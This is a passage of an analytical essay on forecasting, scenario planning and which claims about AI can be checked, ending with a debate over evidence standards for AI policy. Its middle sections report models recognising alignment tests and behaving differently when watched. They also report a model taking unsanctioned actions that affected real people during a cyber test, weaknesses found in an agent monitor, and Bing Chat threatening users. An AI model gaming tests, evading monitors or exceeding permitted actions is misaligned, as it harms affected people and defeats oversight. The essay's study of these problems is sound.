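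This is good evidence that scenarios affected how the company used its money and attention. It is weaker evidence that the company chose the right projects, because projects with priority tend to go more smoothly. Phadnis was also an author of the original case study, and Schoemaker founded a firm that specialises in scenario planning. Their accounts of failure are useful partly because they have less reason to exaggerate failures than successes.

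### How scenarios can mislead

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) give the example of people who think a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. It can't be more likely, because a war from any cause includes a war over the Taiwan Strait.

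Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, had found the same problem among experts in a 2005 book. He asked them to work through scenarios for the futures of countries including Canada and Japan, and give probabilities for outcomes that could not happen together. The probabilities should have added up to one, but came to more. Working through each scenario had led the experts to raise their estimate for its outcome without lowering the others enough. The effect was stronger among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. They found it easier to imagine how each outcome might come about.

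An error of this kind could change the power company's decision. One director put the chances of low, medium and high demand at 30, 40 and 30 percent, so preferred to build in stages. Suppose this director spends an afternoon on a vivid story about the rapid spread of AI, raises the chance of high demand to 45 percent, and leaves the other two unchanged.

The probabilities now add up to 115 percent. Dividing each by 1.15 brings the total back to 100 and gives about 26, 35 and 39 percent. At those odds the large station has an expected value of $317 million, compared with $296 million for building in stages. Correcting the total would not undo the mistake, because the director would still switch plans without having learned anything about demand.

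If every probability had risen in the same proportion, the ranking of the plans would have stayed the same. The ranking can change when one story is more vivid than the others and its probability rises more. Planners can reduce this risk by putting equal work into each scenario, or by asking for probabilities before anyone has heard the stories. Scenario planners usually reply that they don't want probabilities at all. Leaving them out avoids the arithmetical error, but managers may still act as if the most memorable story were the most likely.

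The experiments by Schoemaker and Tetlock both suggest that scenarios make neglected outcomes seem more possible. This helps people who have ignored those outcomes but harms people who already gave them enough weight, and a planner can't always tell which kind of person they are working with.

### What forecasting tournaments have shown

Forecasting is easier to study than scenario planning because anyone can check a forecast once the date has passed. Tetlock first checked more than 28,000 predictions by almost 300 experts, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Most of the experts did only slightly better than chance. When experts were completely certain that something would happen, it happened 80 percent of the time.

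From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence, ran forecasting tournaments between five university teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes the data from Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. One question in September 2011 was who would become president of Russia in 2012.

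The organisers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do badly when they are confident and wrong.

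According to Scoblic and Tetlock, the most accurate forecasters scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. Good forecasters broke questions into parts, looked up how often similar events had happened, and kept revising their estimates. Tetlock's team also trained its volunteers and combined their forecasts.

AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 percent of the time. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

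Selection still matters, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion on another test, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

These tournaments provide much stronger evidence than the scenario studies, but only about accuracy, and accurate forecasts don't necessarily change decisions. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by fp21, a group that works on reforming American foreign policy, cites a study of two government forecasting efforts which found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts.

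Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Scoblic and Tetlock write that at three to five years, they become increasingly hard to tell from random guessing. The power company needs about that long to build one unit, and the station will then run for decades. So far, too few long-range forecasts about advanced AI have come due to judge their accuracy.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

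Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining the two methods. Planners first write scenarios for the distant future. For each one, they then look for events in the next few months or years that would suggest the world is moving towards it, and turn these into questions for forecasters. A set of such questions is called a question cluster.

Every question has to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. This makes the questions similar to the unambiguous signposts that Dewar and colleagues wanted, except that forecasters also estimate the chance of reaching each one.

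The article's example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. In one, "Triumphant China", the country leads the world in most fields. The questions meant to give early signs of this scenario included whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its international television network would draw a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

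Using several questions reduces the risk of placing too much weight on one event. People are poor judges of which events matter as they happen. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that American diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they reported. Precise questions also make it harder for someone who likes a scenario to see signs of it everywhere.

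The power company could use the same method to compare "Full Halls", in which demand for electricity keeps rising, with "Lean Machines", in which better chips and models reduce it. Suppose the directors consider the two equally likely and ignore other scenarios. They ask whether the first data centre will draw more than 70 megawatts in the month before the vote. They put the chance at 80 percent if the world is heading for "Full Halls" and 40 percent if it is heading for "Lean Machines".

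At the start, the overall chance of a yes is 60 percent. A yes would raise the probability of "Full Halls" from 50 to 67 percent, and a no would lower it to 25 percent. The directors can also learn something before the reading arrives. If forecasters now put the chance of a yes at 90 percent, the probability of "Full Halls" becomes

0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625, or about 63 percent.

Forecasters can give the 90 percent, and the meter will show how good their forecast was. But the method also needs the 80 and 40 percent, which connect a reading this year with demand in 2045. Nobody can score those figures in time, because there is no record of many worlds that ended in "Full Halls". If the true figures were both 60 percent, the company would learn nothing from the reading about which future was coming, however accurately forecasters had predicted the reading.

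Poorly chosen questions can also produce little information. China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023, so the answer to the question about whether growth would exceed 10 percent was no. But growth that fast would have been surprising even for a country on its way to dominance. If the chance of such growth was 5 percent on that path and 1 percent otherwise, the answer reduced the odds of "Triumphant China" by only about 4 percent.

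Some of the questions that matter most to policymakers don't fit the method. Policymakers want to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, but Scoblic and Tetlock concede that nobody can define "threat" and "interest" precisely enough for a forecaster. Planners can also know the chance that a president will leave office without knowing what the departure would mean. Scoblic and Tetlock expect clusters of questions to make the distant future gradually clearer as some questions close and planners write new ones.

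Tetlock and Scoblic also have an interest in the proposal's success. Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment, a forecasting company that promoted the article in its *Future of Foresight Webinar*, where Scoblic represented another firm, Event Horizon.

RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a five-step procedure, which Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners first agree on the decision and the people it affects. They then write scenarios, break them down into causes and observable signs, and keep the questions whose answers would be most useful. They revise the scenarios as forecasts change, and brief policymakers at the points in the year when plans are due.

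This procedure addresses two common failures by giving forecasters questions that bear on a decision and scenario planners a reason to return to their work. The authors call it exploratory, and nobody has yet compared its results with those of ordinary scenario planning. Part of that comparison would be fairly easy. Two teams could start with the same scenarios and plan, with only one receiving regular forecasts. Within a couple of years, researchers could see whether that team changed its plan sooner or for better reasons, though the effect on the plan's long-term results would take much longer to appear.

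## Which claims about AI cannot be checked, and why?

A power company cannot check a forecast of how much electricity AI systems will use in 2045, because nobody has built those systems. Other claims are hard to check for different reasons. For example, a model may behave differently during a test, or its developer may keep the test results private. Some of these obstacles will disappear if people wait or get better access, but others probably won't.

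The table lists six obstacles, with an alarming and a reassuring claim that each one affects. Many real claims face several at once.

| Obstacle | Alarming claim | Reassuring claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not exist yet | AI will outperform people at every task by 2030 | No AI will do so before 2060 |
| The model may recognise the test | This model would sabotage its developer's work | This model would never do that |
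| A company withholds the evidence | AI is greatly speeding up the company's research | The speed-up is still small |
| The event could happen only once | AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe | The chance is below 1 percent |
| Nobody agrees on a measure | Some AI systems suffer | AI systems feel nothing |
| The comparison is missing | A new law made AI more dangerous | The law prevented an accident |

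### Systems that do not exist yet

People who forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive don't get the feedback that rain forecasters get the next day. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues had no resolved forecasts of AGI's arrival to score, so nobody could say whose method worked best.

A 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive found that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of the historical predictions were informal and had vague targets, so this result may understate the accuracy of newer forecasts that use data on chips and investment, but those forecasts have no record of success either.

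A forecaster with a good record on short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain exam by next year, may still be unreliable about when machines will match human abilities in general. AI researchers have little practice in forecasting, and practised forecasters know less about the technology. Sarma and colleagues found no evidence on which kind of expertise should count for more.

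Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, could show how close the goal is, but they quickly become less informative. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, so they were hard to tell apart. Models, including GPT-4, may also score well because they saw some of the questions in training. When researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time.

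Other forecasts compare the computing power available to developers with that of the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster's starting guess can largely determine the predicted date. Sarma and colleagues also found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust signals, but specific dates weak ones. Even those trends mainly show what developers can afford to train, and are a much poorer guide to what the resulting systems will be able to do.

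Many claims about advanced AI cannot be checked yet because the evidence is not available, and people disagree about whether it will arrive early enough to use. Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research slightly at first, then modestly, then dramatically, with products on the market at each stage. People could then learn about advanced systems from weaker ones. Others think that AI could compress years of progress into months inside a laboratory, before outsiders notice. If they are right, people will be able to check many of these claims only after the important decisions have been made.

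### Models that recognise a test

Testers can put an existing model in difficult situations and count how often it misbehaves. The count is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to doubt that it does. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

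This makes a good result harder to interpret, though it does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. The model could have considered the possibility and still behaved as usual.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4 percent of runs. They would see the same rate from a model that misbehaves 0.4 percent of the time everywhere. More runs would not help them tell the two models apart, just as a larger survey would not tell a power company about businesses that never reply.

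If the testers looked only at runs in which the model wrote nothing about suspecting a test, they would have 40 out of every 1,000. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of bad behavior could still be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it behaved well in 1,000 such runs, the limit would be 0.3 percent. The 40 runs might also be unusual in some other way, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

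Anthropic has looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and a judge scored them. The scores meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema finds Anthropic's wording confusing, so the exact meaning of these figures is open to dispute. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to correct the test results.

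A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour look less serious than it is. In 2026 AISI asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

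Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat this as important evidence, even though someone could dismiss it as behaviour in a game, and their case is strong. The people in the original incident were real, and the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The incident is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

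According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on recognizing the test may not.

To settle such disputes, testers need situations that a model cannot distinguish from real work, or evidence that it behaves the same way whether or not it expects a test. Records of real use also help, although serious misbehaviour may be too rare to show up in them. The obstacle is practical, but it may grow as models get better at recognising tests.

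### Evidence that a company withholds

Some of the best evidence about AI is private. AI companies know how much their own models speed up their research, while outsiders mostly have to guess. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, got unusually good access to this kind of evidence at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

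METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose which of its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly what is missing. This includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating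 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The published evidence relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a fairly small speed-up, and readers who accept a twofold speed-up are partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

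There are good reasons to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything would let others check METR's reasoning, but they might still disagree about the conclusion.

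A company can mislead people by withholding information, even when its public statement is accurate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Few readers of the public version would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

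Some people can check a claim of this kind when others can't. Anthropic's staff could examine the evidence in August, METR could by October, and the public still can't. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. If a second team of evaluators studied the same evidence, the public could see how much the conclusions depended on METR's judgement.

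### Events that could happen only once

Suppose one expert puts the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe in the next ten years at 1 percent, and another puts it at 20 percent. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first expert had given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 80 percent. Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should raise the probability that the first was right from 50 percent to only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80), or about 55 percent, so the ten years would do little to settle the dispute.

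A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability that the second expert was right to about 95 percent, but it would come too late for anyone to act on the answer.

Weather forecasters can check their 20 percent forecasts by counting how often it rained on the days they gave that chance. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, but people can divide a claim about its probability into steps and look for evidence on each one. One route to catastrophe might require a model that attempts serious harm, monitoring that fails to stop it, and people who cannot contain the damage. If someone gives these steps chances of 30, 20 and 5 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

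The AISI incident is evidence about the first step, though the harm was far smaller. There is also some evidence about the second step. METR reports that two researchers spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Almost nothing is known about the third step. If its chance were 50 percent instead of 5, the total would be 3 percent, so good evidence about the first two steps does little to settle the total.

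The steps can also depend on each other. A model capable of very serious harm may also be good at avoiding monitors, so evidence about monitoring from weaker models could make the total too low. The calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Still, two people who disagree about the total can use the steps to find where they disagree, and some of those disagreements may be testable.

### Experiences, and other things nobody can measure

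It may be impossible in principle to check whether AI systems have experiences such as pain or pleasure. Researchers who study consciousness in people can compare brain activity with what people say they feel. A language model's statements about its feelings are much weaker evidence, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about feelings and its developers may have trained it to describe itself in a certain way. It could say it was in pain without feeling anything, or deny a feeling it did have.

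Theories of consciousness do not settle whether a machine is conscious, because they use different standards. Some connect experience with how a system processes information, and others with having a living body. A machine could meet the first standard and fail the second, and more measurements of it would not show which standard is right.

Anthropic's technical report on Mythos 5.2 includes a model welfare assessment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Such assessments can study how a model describes its situation and what it seems to prefer. Researchers can also check whether a model's reports about its internal states are accurate in cases they can measure. Accurate reports would give researchers reason to take the model's other statements about itself more seriously, but would not show that it felt anything. A widely accepted theory of consciousness, tested on people and animals,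 would help more, though researchers would still have to assume that it applied to machines.

Some claims lack an agreed measure simply because people have not agreed on how to define the terms. AI is very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent involve. Some researchers therefore doubt that there is a single threshold to forecast. But if AGI means expert performance at every task, the threshold is clear enough, even if progress towards it is hard to measure.

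The choice of definition can change an AI forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of human labour, which also requires people to put the machines to work, was 2116. People who seem to disagree about dates may be answering different questions, and they can fix that by agreeing on a definition, without waiting for new evidence.

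### What would have happened otherwise

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the company was progressing at twice its old rate, that guess implies it would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure would be 1.5 times. Nobody observed either rate, because there was no otherwise identical company whose staff worked without AI.

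Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work isn't a good substitute for measuring it. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial, published by METR in 2025, in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools than without them but believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the trial still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. METR could measure the effect because it compared many separate tasks. A company cannot easily do the same for its whole research programme, where a discovery by one team changes what the others work on.

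Claims about the effects of laws are hard to check for the same reason. Suppose a country requires outside tests before companies release new AI models, and there is no serious accident in the next five years. Supporters may say the law worked, and opponents may say there would have been no accident anyway. If there is an accident, supporters can still say there would have been more without the law.

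Researchers can find partial evidence of whether a law prevents harm. If a required test finds a dangerous fault and the company fixes it before release, the law has probably prevented some harm. Researchers can also compare countries with and without the law, but companies often sell the same model everywhere, so a law in one country may change the models that people use in another. A government could apply the rule to some companies earlier than others, ideally choosing them at random. This would work better for a rule that covers thousands of businesses using AI than for one that covers a handful of leading developers. Such comparisons can show a law's average effect, but nobody can know for certain whether it prevented a particular accident.

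### Claims that a system is safe

Reassuring claims that an existing model cannot do something are often harder to check than alarming claims that it can. One success proves that the model can do a task, but however often it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong instructions. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said this judgement was uncertain. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which was enough for a reasonable judgement but not for proof.

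A safety claim can also be right when the evidence offered for it is poor. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that a survey Anthropic had used was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence.

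But METR accepted the conclusion because by May it had better evidence. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that automated its research might not disclose it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's next report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone who heard only the first finding would be more reassured than the evidence justified.

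### How the obstacles change

The claim about Opus 4.6 became easier to check within a few months because people could test and use the model. Claims about future models often become easier to check in the same way. Nobody can test them until the developer has built the model. Even then, the model's ability to recognise tests may complicate testing, and the public may have to wait for results that the developer keeps private.

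Claims can also become harder to check. MMLU was once a good test of which of two models knew more, but it is now nearly useless for comparing the best ones. If newer models recognise tests more often, a clean result from a newer model is weaker evidence than the same result from an older one. And if a company stops publishing its data, claims that depend on that data can suddenly become impossible to check.

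## How much evidence should AI policy demand?

Governments have to make rules for AI while many claims about it remain impossible to check. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review research for policymakers, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma." Officials who act early may commit a country to rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

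California faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future risks from the most advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that several of the state's members of Congress saw little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

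### A high standard for large commitments

Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues defend a version of Newsom's view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", because a law based on a misunderstanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They do not define the phrase, but it presumably covers a ban on releasing some models and not a duty to report accidents.

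They also want researchers to study marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but anyone can find the same instructions online in a minute, its marginal risk is small. Researchers can only forecast marginal risk until a model exists to be measured, so a high standard of evidence would postpone most commitments about future models until those models are built.

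As an alternative to waiting, Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause large cyberattacks could still agree on how to respond if it did. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a similar plan, in which companies and governments commit in advance to restrictions that start only when a model shows a dangerous capability. Such triggers work only if someone notices the capability in time, which is harder if models can detect tests or companies keep results private.

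Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can't base such an estimate on similar past events, as car insurers do, because there are none. They also have no theory of AI comparable to the physics that asteroid forecasts partly rest on, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

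Judgements about the risk from AI differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts and skilled forecasters tried to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave a figure close to zero.

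Track records can't show which forecasters to believe about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

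This is a strong argument against treating any of these estimates as a measurement, but it does not show what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This is a stricter condition than robustness, because a robust strategy may be worse than doing nothing in futures where the danger never appears. Taken literally, their condition rules out every hedge that helps only if the danger is real, as fire insurance does. One reader of the essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

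### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from emerging. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily. For example, developers can train a model not to insult a group, but the model may still associate that group with more negative words and ideas, which is harder to detect.

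A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

Many AI researchers work for or receive money from companies that new rules would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had ties to for-profit companies that they had not listed in it. These ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Those cases show that an industry can exploit a demand for proof, but the danger turned out to be real in all of them. A fair test would also include false alarms, where the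 people who asked for more evidence were right.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal distinguishes what they call substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, which can help reduce that ignorance.

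They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments could set up institutes to study AI, and require developers to register advanced models, have outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. Officials would see the full documents and the public a redacted version. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would give companies a reason to take the paperwork seriously. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted 9 of the 15 and partly adopted 5 more. Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a national institute.

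Some developers will find these duties burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to carry out many of them. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because people found it persuasive. This argument is mostly convincing, though officials can also misread what they receive.

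The two groups disagree most clearly about thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues say that no solid evidence supports the thresholds in current policies. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power can be a poor guide to danger. But if a threshold determines only who has to register, a mistake means some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. The same mistake would matter much more if the threshold determined which models companies could release.

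Process rules help most with evidence that companies withhold. Under such rules, a regulator could have read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The rules help much less with systems that do not exist yet, because a government could hold every document a developer has written and still not know how the next model will behave.

### Matching the evidence to the rule

Both groups in effect want the standard of proof to rise with the cost of the rule, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a harm of size H if a suspected danger is real. If officials want the lowest expected cost, the rule is worthwhile when the probability of the danger, p, is high enough that p × H > C, or

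p > C/H.

Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion. A $4 billion ban that would certainly prevent it is worthwhile only if the accident is otherwise more than 40 percent likely. A reporting duty costs $10 million but has only a one-in-ten chance of leading someone to prevent the accident. That chance is worth $1 billion if the accident would otherwise happen, so the duty is worthwhile if the accident is more than 1 percent likely. Officials whose estimates range from 5 to 30 percent could therefore adopt the duty and reject the ban without agreeing on a figure. The calculation is much less useful for human extinction, because people disagree about how to value the loss and their estimates of its probability differ a hundredfold.

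The seventeen researchers have since moved towards Casper and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) is an interview with Rishi Bommasani about a later paper by all seventeen and three others. Bommasani says policy can help produce evidence faster, and acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to block regulation. The paper's suggestions include legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Part of the remaining difference is that Bommasani speaks of giving companies incentives to accept outside tests, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require them.

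In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. Their current view differs from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) mainly in emphasis, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in that earlier work.

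They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to test it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agents could not yet do open-ended research, and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic does not contradict this, because it concerned well-specified tasks.

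They want a broad set of defences, centred on making society more resilient. That fits well with their demand for evidence, since better-secured computers are useful whether or not attackers use AI. It will not satisfy people who think a future system could overcome every defence. The expectation that slow institutions will limit AI's effects is also an assumption about systems that nobody has built.

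### How far past behaviour is a guide

These disputes over policy reflect a disagreement about method. Some people who follow Hume think observations of real AI systems should count for much more than reasoning about future ones. Hume held that people learn what causes what from experience, and nobody has experience of a machine far more intelligent than people. Hume also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together". Even if each step in a nine-step argument is 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all nine are true is only 39 percent.

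A long chain of assumptions is a reason to doubt any conclusion, including the conclusion that AI will be safe. Someone who expects developers to keep future AI under control may be assuming that developers will notice problems and find a solution, that the solution will still work on stronger models, and that every competitor will use it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, attacks a cruder form of empiricism. In this fictional dialogue, a spokesperson for an investment scheme boasts that past investors got back 144 percent of their money after two years, and says that expecting anything else would require trusting theories about the manager's hidden motives. Another character replies that "the manager is honest" is also a theory about hidden motives. Honesty and fraud both fit the payments so far, because a fraudster would pay early investors to attract more.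 Yudkowsky thinks the good behaviour of current AI models is similarly ambiguous, since stronger models might behave well only until they could win a conflict with people.

This is Goodman's problem with emeralds, and Yudkowsky is right that nobody can escape it by calling one extrapolation empirical. But the example gives the suspicious theory an unfair advantage. People distrust a fund that earns 20 percent every year because they know of many frauds and very few honest funds that do so well. Nobody has comparable experience of very powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky accepts that simple extrapolation is reasonable when nothing else bears on the question, as with the mass of an electron. He also accepts that the more complicated argument does not always win, so people have to argue about the case itself.

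It is also unclear how many people reason like the spokesperson. One reviewer of the dialogue looked for anyone who had argued that AI won't kill everyone because it hasn't done so yet, and found nobody. Another reader replied that people rely on the same intuition when they end a discussion by calling a risk "hypothetical".

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have to work on a problem before it appears, so they can't run the decisive experiment. But they can sometimes show that a method or an argument will not work. If a safety method already fails on today's models, and stronger models are at least as hard to control, nobody should rely on it for those models. Success today is weaker evidence, because the method may still fail on stronger models.

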